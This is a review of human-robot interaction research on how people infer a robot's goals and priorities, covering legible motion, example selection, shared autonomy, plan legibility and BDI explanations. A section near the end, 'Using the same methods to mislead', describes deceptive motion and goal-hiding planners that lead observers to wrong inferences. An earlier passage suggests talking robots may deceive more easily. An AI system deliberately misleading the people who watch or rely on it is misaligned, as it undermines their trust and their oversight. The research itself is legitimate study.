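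Wortham's thesis reports that people who watched the talking robot on video were much more likely to say they understood its behaviour. They were also more accurate, so some of the extra confidence was justified. Wortham nevertheless suggests that talking robots might deceive us more easily than silent ones, because a voice could raise confidence just as well when the words are misleading.

He also dressed the robot in a simple bee-like cover. People thought the covered robot was more intelligent and likeable than the bare one, although the two behaved almost identically. They also understood it better, perhaps because they looked at it more closely. But the cover distracted them from the robot's account of its own decisions, so the account improved their understanding less than it did with the bare robot. An observer's accuracy can apparently depend on how interesting a robot looks, even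 when its behaviour is nearly the same.

The live display changed people's impressions in ways that had little to do with accuracy. In the online R5 experiment, 65% of people who saw the display said the robot was "thinking", compared with 36% of those who didn't, but both groups rated its intelligence about the same. At the science centre, the gap in "thinking" responses was smaller, at 56% to 46%, and could be due to chance.

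Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham (2019), in *Robots That Make Sense*, moved the display to a phone app that draws the active drives next to the robot in the camera's view. They expected the app to give people a more accurate picture of R5, and they tried it on 45 people at the University of Bath. The results they report are ratings of people's impressions of the robot, which don't show whether people understood what it was doing. On five-point scales, people with the app rated it more alive (3.27 against 2.39), livelier and friendlier, but no more intelligent. The paper contradicts itself about which group had the app, and these figures follow the version in its results.

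### Watching a robot learn

A robot's priorities are harder to infer while it is still learning, because its behaviour keeps changing. If a cleaning robot knocks over a vase, it may have no reason to avoid vases, or it may not have learned how to avoid them yet.

For *Can You See How I Learn?* (2025), Hilpert, Hou and colleagues interviewed nine people, who watched a simulated character learn to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes and described what they thought was going on. They then showed two simulated robots to 34 people online. One robot had to cross a room, clean up two patches of dirt, avoid the vases and find the exit. The other was a robot arm that had to push a box of medicine across a table to where a patient could reach it.

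Participants watched three clips of each robot, from early, middle and late in its training. After each clip they estimated, as a percentage, how far the robot had learned its task. Their estimates rose from clip to clip for both robots. They thought the cleaning robot was learning faster at first and the arm was learning faster later, which matched the rewards the two robots earned.

So people can follow a robot's progress quite well by eye, at least when they know what counts as progress. The researchers had told these participants what each robot was for and what earned it rewards. The participants had to judge whether the robot was improving at a task they already knew, which is much easier than working out what the task is.

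The researchers also asked what goals the robot had in each clip. Most of the answers fell into four groups:

- achieving the task, such as cleaning up the dirt or getting the box to the target;
- doing it well, which could mean quickly, efficiently, accurately or safely;
- learning about the surroundings, such as the layout of the room or how far the arm could stretch;
- having no goal at all.

Some people inferred goals that the agent didn't have. In the interviews, one suggestion was that the character wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, but its reward didn't include safety. Hilpert and colleagues take this as a sign that observers project their own understanding of a task onto the agent. Similar answers came up online, even though participants had just read what the rewards were. The arm was rewarded for moving the box closer to the target and for delivering it, but some participants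 thought it also wanted to place the box safely for the patient, as a person would. An arm trained on this reward would have no reason to be gentle if a hard shove delivered the box just as well.

Misjudging a robot's priorities could matter more than misjudging how much it has learned. Someone who watches the trained arm deliver the box neatly twenty times and believes it is trying to be careful may trust it with something fragile. But the arm would be just as likely to deliver the box neatly if that were simply the easiest way to hit the target.

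The study can't show how common such errors are. Asking people what goals a robot has encourages them to name some, and an interview question about what was going on in the agent's "brain" encouraged them to treat it like a person. The researchers sorted the answers by kind but didn't mark them right or wrong. One investigator did most of the sorting for the interviews, though colleagues reviewed the categories at length.

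### Does more watching help?

Ososky, Jentsch and Phillips (2013), in *Human Considerations In The Application Of Cognitive Decision Models For Hri*, showed people a series of video clips of a robot at work and asked them what it was doing and what it would probably do next. Participants felt they knew more about the robot as they saw more clips, but their accounts of its behaviour and functions differed as much as before.

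Two people can describe the same behaviour differently and both be correct, so disagreement alone doesn't show that anyone was wrong. But if people had been learning how the robot worked from the clips, their accounts should have become more alike. It seems more likely that each person grew more comfortable with their own explanation. More clips can't disprove an explanation such as "it's exploring", because it is too vague to be wrong.

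People who work with software agents may overrate their understanding too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed and interviewed software practitioners who use AI assistants. In the survey, 73% of respondents believed that they fully understood their agent's behaviour, and fewer than 1% said that they didn't understand it at all. But almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. The interviewees may have been more modest, but people are also more likely to notice gaps in their understanding when they have to explain what an agent does than when they answer a survey question. Both results are self-assessments, so they can't show which group was more accurate.

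Participants had only a few minutes with R5. Office workers shared a room with Team Buddy for three weeks, and one of them worked out its charging pattern. Accuracy might therefore improve a good deal over longer periods, but none of the experiments with R5, the simulated cars or the learning robots followed people for that long.

What people see may matter more than how long they watch. According to the Robotics 24/7 article *MIT, Harvard Researchers Examine Cognitive Theories to Clarify Robot Explanations*, experiments that teach people about robots commonly make the mistake of showing many examples of the same task in the same place. Variation theory, an account of how people learn concepts, suggests that observers need to see the robot do the task in different environments and also see it fail. If the delivery robot ran out of charge halfway down a corridor, for example, observers would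 learn that it can misjudge a trip, which they might never suspect after a hundred successful deliveries.

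## Can a robot act in ways that make its purpose clearer?

People who only watch a robot often misread it. Most of the robots in those studies acted without taking observers into account, but a robot could also choose actions that make its purpose clearer. Dragan and Srinivasa developed a way to do this for movement. The robot uses inverse planning to predict which goal an observer would infer from each possible path, then picks a path that leads the observer to the right goal early.

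### Scoring a path by what it reveals

The method assumes that observers expect a robot to keep the cost of its path low, where the cost might simply be the path's length. Suppose the robot's hand started at $S$, has followed a path $\xi$ as far as $Q$, and could be reaching for any of several objects $G$. The observer's probability for each object is then

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \propto \frac{e^{-C(\xi_{S\to Q}) - V_G(Q)}}{e^{-V_G(S)}}\,P(G)$$

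Here $C(\xi_{S\to Q})$ is the cost of the path so far, $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest possible cost of getting from $Q$ to the object, and $P(G)$ is the observer's prior. The fraction compares reaching the object via the observed path with taking the best route from the start. The cost so far is the same for every object, so it cancels out, and the fraction then depends on how much closer the hand has come to each object.

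The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal, $G^*$, over the whole movement:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S\to \xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

The weight $f(t)$ is the time remaining, so clarity at the start counts most and clarity at the very end counts for nothing.

Suppose a hand is reaching for one of two objects. Both are 40 cm in front of it, one 10 cm to the left and the other, its target, 10 cm to the right. Each 5 cm of path carries a penalty of one point, and the observer initially considers both objects equally likely. The straight path heads directly for the target. The wide path moves 10 cm to the right in its first 10 cm forward, drifts out to 12 cm, and comes back in at the end. The table shows the probability the observer assigns to the correct object at each stage.

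| Distance forward | Straight path | Wide path |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 20 cm | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 30 cm | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 40 cm, at the object | 0.98 | 0.98 |

At first the straight path could lead to either object, so it reveals little. With weights of 3, 2, 1 and 0 at these four points, the straight path scores 0.67 and the wide path scores 0.83. The wide path is about 8% longer.

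Dragan and Srinivasa's program starts with the path an observer would expect and gradually changes it to raise the score. The program ends up exaggerating the robot's movements, as animators have long done to make movements readable, although nobody programmed it to do so. The path bends more when the objects are close together, and it may pass nearer to an obstacle than people would expect if that helps them tell the goals apart.

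The score has a flaw, though. In the researchers' main example, where the cost depends on squared speed, swinging further out always makes the correct object more probable, so the program has no reason to stop. A real observer would eventually decide that the robot was broken or was doing something else. The researchers therefore limit the cost of the path:

$$C(\xi) \le b$$

The paths within this limit are called a trust region because the model of the observer is trusted only for those paths. Finding the right value of $b$ requires tests with people.

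### What people made of the bent path

In the first test, 432 people watched online as a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm moved towards one of two objects. Some stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. They averaged 6.75 for the bent path and 5.73 for the straight one, while guessing at random times would average 2.5. The difference between the paths was statistically significant, but the path accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores.

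The other participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. The straight path matched better for the dot and the human arm, but not for HERB. The researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object and got five different answers. One person thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object for support. This disagreement is a problem for the method, which needs a single cost function to represent what observers expect. A robot with an unfamiliar body may have to learn a different cost function for each person.

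In a second experiment, 297 people watched the dot follow one of seven paths. One was straight, and the others had cost limits that doubled from 10 to 320. Legibility rose until the limit reached 40 and then levelled off. It didn't fall significantly even at 320, although Dragan and Srinivasa had expected it to fall at high limits. However, they noticed that people who saw the most exaggerated path either stopped the video almost at once or waited until the end, so the score could have missed confusion partway through.

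They therefore showed 90 more people only the first half of a path. Confidence, with wrong answers counted as negative, was higher at a limit of 40 than for either the straight path or the most exaggerated one. People who saw the most exaggerated path were also more likely to think the dot was heading for neither object. *Generating Legible Motion* (2013) concludes that confidence drops significantly outside the trust region. This conclusion is based on the smaller follow-up, which used a dot on a screen, so it is still unclear how much a real robot can exaggerate its motion before it confuses people.

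A straight path is sometimes the most legible one. With three objects in a row, for example, any bend in the path to the middle one would point to a neighbour. Exaggerating the reach also helped less for the human arm than for the dot or HERB. People who saw the arm's exaggerated reach answered accurately but late, and Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that even a slightly odd human movement makes people hesitate. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa found that when a robot swung out and then curved back towards its goal, several people thought it was changing its mind.

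Legible motion seems to help people who work beside a robot. In her doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan summarises a study of people sharing a workspace with a robot. Teams worked better and more fluently when the robot moved predictably than when it only avoided collisions, and legible motion brought a further, smaller improvement.

### Choosing examples that reveal priorities

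A robot can bend its path to show its destination on any trip, but it can't show its priorities by how it drives on a trip where its goals don't conflict. Exaggerating a priority is also riskier than exaggerating a reach. The hand ends up at the object whatever path it takes, which soon corrects any false impression. But if the reserve-first delivery robot recharged at 50% battery to make its caution obvious, before a trip that uses 20%, observers would reasonably conclude that it keeps more than 30% in reserve. The real figure is 15%, and nothing later in the trip would correct them.

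Huang and colleagues avoid this problem. Their simulated car always drives exactly as its reward function dictates, and a program selects which traffic situations to show people. To do so, the program needs a model of how someone learns from examples:

$$P(w \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) \propto P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid w)$$

Here $w$ is a possible set of weights in the reward function and $\xi_i$ is the path the car took in situation $i$. At each step, the program adds the situation that most raises the probability of the car's true weights. It stops after ten situations, or earlier if no other situation would raise that probability.

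The choice of examples depends on $P(\xi_i \mid w)$, which describes how readily the observer rules out wrong weights. A perfect observer discards any weights under which some other path would have earned more reward. For this observer, the program needed only one example, because it found a situation where every other set of weights would have produced a slightly different path. A person would never notice differences that small, so the researchers tried five more forgiving models. In the best of them, the observer discards a set of weights only if the path it would have produced is far enough from the robot's actual path to look different.

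The study tested the models on 161 people. After watching the examples, each person saw six new situations and, in each, picked which of four possible paths best fitted the car's driving style. Participants also rated their confidence, which counted for them when they were right and against them when they were wrong.

People who saw the examples from the best forgiving model did significantly better than those who saw the perfect observer's single example ($p = 0.025$). This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers chose the best of five models after seeing the results. Examples from most of the other models helped people little more than the single example did.

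The researchers also made a tougher comparison, with eight situations picked at random, which is closer to what someone would see by riding in the car. The chosen examples did better, but not significantly ($p = 0.23$). When the researchers made sure that the chosen examples covered every driving strategy, such as merging in front of another car and merging behind one, the improvement over the random examples was barely significant ($p = 0.049$). Random examples that covered every strategy did not significantly beat the ordinary random ones ($p = 0.159$).

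The number of examples people saw was barely correlated with how well they did (0.03). Whether they had seen the strategy that the test called for was much more strongly correlated (0.83), which fits their tendency to assume that the car always used the one strategy they had seen.

A perfect observer would need only one demonstration to tell which of the two rules the delivery robot follows, in which the robot starts at 30% charge with no charger at the destination and recharges first. A person who saw only that might conclude that the robot always recharges at 30%. A second demonstration, in which the robot sets off at 30% because the destination has a charger, could prevent that mistake, though a perfect observer would learn nothing new from it. Nobody seems to have tested this with battery decisions.

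### Showing users what the robot thinks they want

Sometimes the goal is the user's, and the robot has to show that it has guessed correctly. In shared autonomy, a person with a motor impairment might steer a robot arm with a joystick while the robot infers which object they want and helps them reach it. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the user can't tell from efficient help which one the robot has inferred, so they keep steering when they could let go, or notice a wrong guess too late.

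Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, make the help itself more revealing. Planning a whole path in advance doesn't work here, because the user may push the joystick in a new direction at any moment, so the robot scores each small movement $a$ separately:

$$L(a) = \log \pi(a \mid s, g^*) - \max_{g \neq g^*} \log \pi(a \mid s, g)$$

In this formula, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ is the probability that a user who wanted object $g$ would make movement $a$ from position $s$, and $g^*$ is the object the robot infers the user wants. The score is high when the movement makes sense for $g^*$ and for no other object. The robot picks the movement with the highest total of $\lambda L(a)$ and progress towards the object. When $\lambda$ is zero, the robot gives ordinary efficient help.

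The researchers tested this in a simulation with 20 people. Each person steered a dot towards one of two targets that lay close together on the far side of the screen. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and participants reported whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred. After a separate trial with each setting, participants rated the robot from 1 to 10.

| | Ordinary help | Medium legibility | High legibility |
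|---|---|---|---|
| Named the robot's inferred goal correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Thought the robot had understood them | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| How intuitive the robot was | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| How well they worked with it | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

With two targets, 54% is about what guessing would produce. The researchers placed the targets to make efficient help ambiguous, so the gap would probably be smaller in most arrangements. Participants also knew which target they wanted, so whenever the robot had guessed right, they could answer correctly by naming their own target. The score therefore partly measures whether they believed the robot had understood them.

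The high setting was the most intuitive, but some people found it too assertive and preferred to work with the medium one.

Fifteen other people used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. With legible help, they pushed the joystick 27% less on average, and their ratings of how intuitive the robot was rose from 5.08 to 8.25. Each reach took 12% longer, at 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9, which is probably worthwhile for someone who finds a joystick tiring.

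Liu and colleagues didn't test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. They warn that legible help could make a wrong guess harder to ignore. Legibility might also help the user spot the error sooner, which was one of their reasons for making the help legible.

### Signalling what people need to know

Legible motion helps only if it conveys something the observer wants to know. Someone who meets a robot in a corridor can usually see which end it is heading for, but may not know which side it will pass on. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) compared motion that signals the robot's destination with motion that signals its passing side. In an artificial hallway 2 metres wide, 45 people walked back and forth putting stickers on easels while a slow wheeled robot came the other way.

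Each person met five versions of the robot. One made its destination clear, one gave no signal, and one signalled a passing side that the program picked at random. A fourth also signalled a passing side, but adapted it to where the person seemed to be going. The fifth used an earlier program, Social Momentum, which exaggerates whichever passing side the robot and the person seem to be settling on.

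The table shows how people rated each version's competence on a nine-point scale. It also shows how long before the closest point of the encounter a comfortable gap was assured, and how much of the avoiding the robot did.

| What the robot signalled | Competence | Gap assured beforehand | Robot's share of avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its destination | 4.62 | 0.08 s | 9% |
| Nothing | 5.05 | 0.28 s | 14% |
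| A fixed passing side | 5.05 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| An adaptive passing side | 5.66 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Passing side, by Social Momentum | 5.75 | 1.63 s | 23% |

In a corridor, signalling the robot's destination worked no better than signalling nothing. The efficient path to one end is already the most legible, so the robot drove straight down the middle, which gave people no new information about where it was going. Participants complained that it ignored where they were.

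The two adaptive versions also got out of people's way, so some of their advantage may come from politeness rather than signalling. The version with a fixed side is a better test of signalling alone, because it chose its side without regard to the person. It settled encounters about a second earlier than the silent robot, and people changed speed less abruptly around it, but they didn't rate it as more competent. Early signals seem to help people move smoothly, but the better ratings seem to require a robot that also responds to the person.

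Goyal and colleagues asked people whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going, and the answers did not differ significantly between the five versions. The timing measure, which the researchers added after the experiment, did show significant differences. From the questionnaire alone, the signals would have appeared to make no difference to legibility.

Passers-by often look at their phones, so the researchers repeated the test with 45 people who had to listen to a recording and answer questions about it as they walked. These people rated the silent robot and the two adaptive ones about the same. But Social Momentum assured a comfortable gap 2.35 seconds beforehand, compared with 1.78 seconds for the other adaptive version and 0.81 seconds for the silent robot. People can apparently respond to a robot's signals without noticing that the signals helped them.

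### Legible plans

A robot can also reveal its goal through the order of its actions. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) gives the example of two partners assembling a cabinet. If one first gathers all the parts of the frame, the other can tell that the drawers are free to work on.

*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* describes how to find such plans with existing software. An ordinary planning program generates up to 200 different plans for the robot's goal. A second program uses plan recognition to calculate the probability an observer would assign to the true goal after each step of each plan. The robot uses the plan whose average probability, minus a penalty for length, is highest.

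The robot has to base this calculation on the observer's beliefs about the world, which may differ from the robot's own. In one example, a scout robot searches a building while its commander follows it on a map that shows no obstacles. The most legible route looks purposeful on that map, but it takes the robot over some real obstacles that an efficient route would avoid.

The paper tests the method on nine standard planning problems. For five of them, the table shows how many times more legible and how many times longer the chosen plans were than the most efficient ones.

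| Problem | More legible, no penalty | Longer, no penalty | More legible, mild penalty | Longer, mild penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving packages | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Stacking blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Ferrying cars | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Crossing a grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Detecting intrusions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without a penalty, some plans looped, repeating actions that pointed to the right goal without getting closer to it. With a mild penalty, the package plans were only 17% longer than the most efficient ones but kept just a fifth of their gain in legibility, and the grid plans were still 22% longer and no clearer. Some tasks can't be done in a clearer way, so a robot would have to communicate its goal by other means. The test involved no people, so the gains hold only for an observer who reasons as the program assumes.

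The same caution applies to the experiments by Faria and colleagues, which paired two simulated agents. The leader knew the order in which they had to collect six items, and the follower had to work it out by watching the leader. Neither could pick up an item alone. On the larger grids, a follower with a legible leader identified the next item roughly 8 to 17 steps sooner than one whose leader took the most efficient route. The teams with legible leaders also finished significantly sooner on five of the seven grid sizes.

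Legibility was less useful against opponents. When two agents had to catch seven fleeing prey, the legible team needed about 90 steps on the smallest grid and the efficient team about 113, but both teams took equally long on the two larger grids. Faria and colleagues suspect that the prey can group together while a legible leader spends time signalling. The follower agents inferred goals with Bayes' rule, much as the leader was designed to expect, so human teammates would probably benefit less.

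### Where the observer stands

Dragan and Srinivasa's original method assumes an observer who can see everything. When a robot's hand swings out to the right, someone across the table can easily tell that it is reaching for the object on the right, but someone sitting beside the robot may barely see the swing because the hand is moving towards or away from them.

Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore calculate the cost of a path from how the path looks in the observer's two-dimensional view. From the side, the farther of two bottles looks higher, so a robot reaching for it should swing upwards. This path has the same cost as the original but is less legible to someone looking down from above.

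People watching a simulated robot arm named the correct goal 20% of the time when its path ignored their viewpoint and 44% of the time when the path accounted for it. The improvement is large, but 44% is still poor. If people were choosing between two bottles, as in the paper's main example, it is slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, and the path that ignored their viewpoint misled them. The researchers suggest that the robot could use its head and torso as well as its arm.

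Objects can also block an observer's view of the robot. The robot's movements while hidden cannot affect what the observer infers, so the best plan is to move straight through hidden areas and exaggerate only where people can see. In a test with 94 people, a dot had to cross a hidden area with a small window in it. The original method produced a path that swung wide and missed the window, while the new method's path went through it. People who saw the new path understood the goal significantly better.

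A robot with several observers may have to choose which of them to plan its path for. In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni simulated a robot waiter heading for one of two tables, with diners in five seats at one of them. When the robot's path ignored where people were looking, a diner facing away from most of the room could see the robot for 25% of its trip. Paths planned for that diner raised this to about 44%.

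In an online study, 300 people watched the robot from each seat and moved a slider to show which table they thought it was approaching. Participants who could see only part of the room were right for longer when the path was planned for their own seat than when it was planned for someone else's. The size of the difference depended on both how much of the room they could see and how close their seat was to the intended diner's, so Taylor and colleagues conclude that a robot needs to know the layout of the room to plan for several people at once.

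### Using the same methods to mislead

A robot that can predict what an observer will infer can also mislead the observer. In the two-object reach, if the legibility score used the other object in place of the true goal, the hand would swing left on its way to the object on the right. After 10 cm, the observer would give the wrong object a probability of 0.77. Dragan's thesis extends the method to deceptive motion, and Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that a robot could also deceive by making its most revealing movements where nobody can see them.

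Plans can also mislead observers. The paper on plan legibility describes a planner by Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati that can make a robot's goal either clearer or more obscure. A later version reveals the goal to friendly observers while hiding it from hostile ones. Hiding a goal can be legitimate, such as when a security robot needs to keep its route from burglars.

Someone can mislead observers about a robot's priorities without making it do anything unusual. A seller who wanted the task-first delivery robot to look cautious could demonstrate it only at 15% battery. The trip uses 20%, so the robot would have to recharge first every time. People who had seen only those demonstrations would probably expect it to recharge at 30% too. Instead, it would set off at once and arrive with 10% left and no charger in the room.

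## When should a robot explain a decision, and what should it say?

A seller can mislead people about the delivery robot by choosing which trips they see. The robot could correct them by stating its rule, without waiting for its battery to run low somewhere that would reveal the rule. But few people want a commentary on every trip, and much of what a robot could say about one decision wouldn't help a listener predict the next.

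### When people want an explanation

In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 people about a robot that helps in a kitchen. In the paper's main example, someone asks the robot to put the dirty cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, but it drives to the dishwasher first, without the cups.

Participants read about several household tasks, each with an action that they were likely to find odd. They rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3. Someone with even odds, for example, would go from a 50% chance of wanting an explanation to a 77% chance. The fitted model was

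$$\text{odds of wanting an explanation} = 0.22 \times 3.30^{s}$$

where $s$ is the surprise rating. If the ratings entered the model as 1 to 5, people who weren't surprised at all would still want an explanation about 42% of the time, and people at the midpoint of the scale 89% of the time.

The participants were all volunteers from universities, and 70% were between 25 and 34. The analysis seems to treat the 120 answers as independent, although each person gave several, so the true uncertainty around the figure of 3.3 is probably wider than the reported range of 1.93 to 5.62. Every scenario included an odd action, so the results are weak evidence of how often people want explanations of routine ones.

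People seem to want an explanation when a robot fails, however it behaves. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched videos of a robot that couldn't hand over a cup because the cup was slightly out of reach. The six versions differed in how the robot moved its arm and whether it shook its head, and people wanted an explanation in all of them. When the robot shook its head without moving its arm, they wanted to know why it had disobeyed them. A delivery robot that drives to its charger with a parcel on board could also look disobedient.

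Researchers agree less about whether the explanation should come before, during or after the action. *Self-Explaining Social Robots* (Stange, Hassan and colleagues, 2022) cites one experiment in which undesirable behaviour was better explained afterwards than beforehand, and another in which people preferred to hear the explanation while the robot was acting. Recharging can take half an hour, and a colleague waiting for a parcel would presumably want to know about the delay when it begins.

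### What people find useful

Wang and colleagues also wrote six explanations for each odd action and asked participants how useful each one was, from 1 to 5.

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| The action | 1.53 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The key facts behind the decision | 4.38 |
| The key facts and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| A long list of the robot's beliefs | 3.88 |
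| A long list of the robot's intentions | 3.34 |

The goal probably scored so badly because people already knew it. Someone who has just asked a robot to load the dishwasher learns nothing from hearing that this is its goal. They don't know that the dishwasher door is closed and that the robot can't open it with its hands full.

Even a long list of beliefs was rated much higher than the goal, presumably because the list included the fact that mattered. Wang and colleagues report only averages and spreads for these ratings, so the smaller gaps, such as the one between 4.38 and 4.06, could be due to chance, but the gap between the key facts and the goal is far too large for that.

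### Detecting the surprise and assembling the reason

Based on these results, Wang and colleagues wrote two algorithms for BDI agents, whose programs consist largely of ready-made plans. Each plan has a trigger, a list of steps, and a condition that must hold before the agent can adopt the plan. The delivery robot might have two plans for a newly loaded parcel, "deliver now" and "recharge first", with different conditions.

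One algorithm decides when to explain by keeping, for every action, a list of the actions that the user would expect to follow it. If the robot's next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and then adds it, on the assumption that it won't surprise the user again. The lists can start empty, in which case the robot explains everything once, or they can start with common pairs such as opening a door and going through it. The robot can also keep separate lists for different users.

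The algorithm can miss surprises that would teach people the robot's rule, because its lists record which actions follow each other but not the circumstances. Suppose a colleague expects the delivery robot to load a parcel and drive off, so the list for loading starts with driving off. The first time the robot loads a parcel and docks at the charger, it explains itself and adds docking to the list. A week later, it loads another parcel at 30% battery and drives off, because this time the destination has a charger. A colleague who had concluded that the robot always recharges at 30% would be surprised, but the robot would give no explanation because driving off was already on the list.

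The other algorithm selects what the robot says. It collects the conditions that led the robot to its current plan, including those of any larger plan that the current one serves. It then searches the remaining steps for the first one that will change any of these conditions. In the kitchen, the condition is that the dishwasher is closed and the step is opening it, so the robot can say that it is going over to open the dishwasher because the door is closed. The delivery robot could say, "My battery is at 30% and there is no charger at the destination, so I am going to charge."

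Wang and colleagues ran both algorithms in a simulated household, using a standard platform for BDI programs. They did not test the resulting explanations on people or on a real robot.

### Reporting a preference

An explanation that lists only facts can leave out why those facts led to this choice. Two robots could both know that their battery is at 30% and that the next room has no charger, yet only one of them would recharge. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues therefore build explanations from beliefs, desires and "valuings", which are statements that the agent prefers one option to another. They took the idea from research on how people explain their own behaviour.

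Winikoff (2026) illustrates the method in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* with an agent that wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen if it has a staff card, decent free coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop if it has money. The program stores these options as a tree, with the goal at the top, the choices below it and the individual actions at the bottom.

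Suppose the agent picks up its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. Asked why it picked up the card, the program works its way up the tree from that action. At each choice, it checks the options that the agent didn't take. If an option was unavailable, the reason it was unavailable goes into the explanation as a belief. If it was available, the agent must have liked it less, so the explanation gets a valuing. The full answer has six parts:

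- the agent wanted kitchen coffee;
- it had its own card;
- a staff card was available;
- Ann was not in her office;
- it preferred using its own card to using a colleague's;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

Most of this is irrelevant to someone who only wonders why the agent didn't borrow a colleague's card. For that contrastive question, the program drops everything the two options have in common and keeps only the facts that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. If the person just asks "why?", the program finds the alternatives the agent could have chosen and combines the answers for all of them.

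Winikoff compared full and contrastive explanations on 1,000 randomly generated trees. The typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer once the full explanation had more than about ten parts.

The delivery robot's explanation under this method depends on how its programmer wrote the reserve rule. If the programmer made both plans available and ranked recharging above delivering, the explanation would include a valuing, such as "I prefer recharging first to delivering now." A listener could easily take this to mean that the robot always recharges first. If the programmer instead made the rule a condition of the "deliver now" plan, the explanation would include a belief: "I would have arrived with less than 15%, and there is no charger there." The belief is more informative about the robot's priorities because it includes the circumstances in which recharging comes first. Winikoff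 notes that the tree can also record the effects of each option, which would let the program explain why it prefers one.

### A drone with a low battery

Winikoff then tested the explanations on people recruited online and analysed 104 responses after removing careless and inconsistent ones. Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about search-and-rescue drones. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones and a third got none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations side by side.

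Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. Median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones for the pancake robot, and 3.67 and 3.17 for the drones. But neither kind led to significantly more trust than no explanation. People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two.

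In one scenario, which closely resembles the delivery robot's decision, a drone has accepted a request to guide a rescue worker, but its battery is low and it flies towards a charging station. The full explanation listed the low battery, the drone's goal of helping with the rescue, that it had not yet reached the station, and the absence of new requests. The contrastive explanation was that the drone flew towards the station instead of charging its battery because it wasn't there yet. People tended to prefer the full explanation.

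The contrastive explanation compared flying to the station with charging, which the drone couldn't do until it got there. Hardly anyone would have asked about that comparison. Most people would want to know why the drone was going to charge when it had agreed to guide someone. Winikoff suspects a similar mismatch in one of the pancake scenarios, where the explanation compared using a spatula with tossing the pancake, and recommends letting users name the alternative. The full explanation at least mentioned the battery, but it left out why charging came before the rescue worker and how low the battery had to be.

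People who had read the full explanation were also less confident that the drone had done the right thing than people who had read none ($p = 0.012$). Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may undermine confidence. The explanation may also have given people good reasons for doubt. It cited a lack of new requests, although the drone had just accepted one, and readers may have wondered why that request didn't count. In the other two drone scenarios, the full explanations mentioned a task of guiding the rescue worker when the drone was actually delivering supplies. Such slips could reduce trust in an explanation of any length.

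Participants also never had to predict what the drone would do next, so the experiment can't show whether they learned anything about the drone's priorities from either kind of explanation.

### A robot that explains its needs

Stange and colleagues built a robot that explains its behaviour in terms of its own needs. They programmed Pepper, a wheeled humanoid, with five needs: certainty, energy, social contact, relaxation and entertainment. The program also tracks the user's needs for contact and rest. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that grows over time, and events can also raise it. For example, the robot's need for social contact rises when someone enters the room.

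The robot considers several possible plans and predicts how strong each need would be after each one. It scores a plan by adding up the squares of these predictions, with a weight for each need:

$$f = \sum_i w_i n_i^2$$

Here $n_i$ is the predicted level of need $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The robot picks the plan with the lowest score. Squaring makes one very strong need count for more than several mild ones, and the weights set the robot's priorities when its needs conflict.

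Suppose the battery is critically low, so that charging is an option. The robot's need for energy is 0.8, and charging would lower it to 0.1. Its need for social contact is 0.6, and approaching the user would lower it to 0.1. For simplicity, the table ignores the other needs and the growth of needs over time.

| Plan | Energy need afterwards | Contact need afterwards | Score with equal weights | Score if contact counts triple |
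|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.37 | 1.09 |
| Approach the user | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

With equal weights, the robot charges. If contact counts triple, it approaches the user.

The robot builds its explanations from templates. If someone asks what it is doing, it names the action, such as driving to the charging station. If they ask why, it gives its intention, and if they then ask for more, it adds the need behind that intention. It describes a need above 0.7 as "high" and one between 0.3 and 0.7 as "medium". In the example, the robot with equal weights would say that it wanted to charge because its need for energy was high. The other robot would say that it wanted to establish contact because its need for social contact was medium.

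Both explanations are true, but neither includes the weights. A listener wouldn't know that the second robot's need for energy was stronger than its need for contact, so they wouldn't learn that contact takes priority. The explanation would be much more useful if the robot also named the strongest need it passed over.

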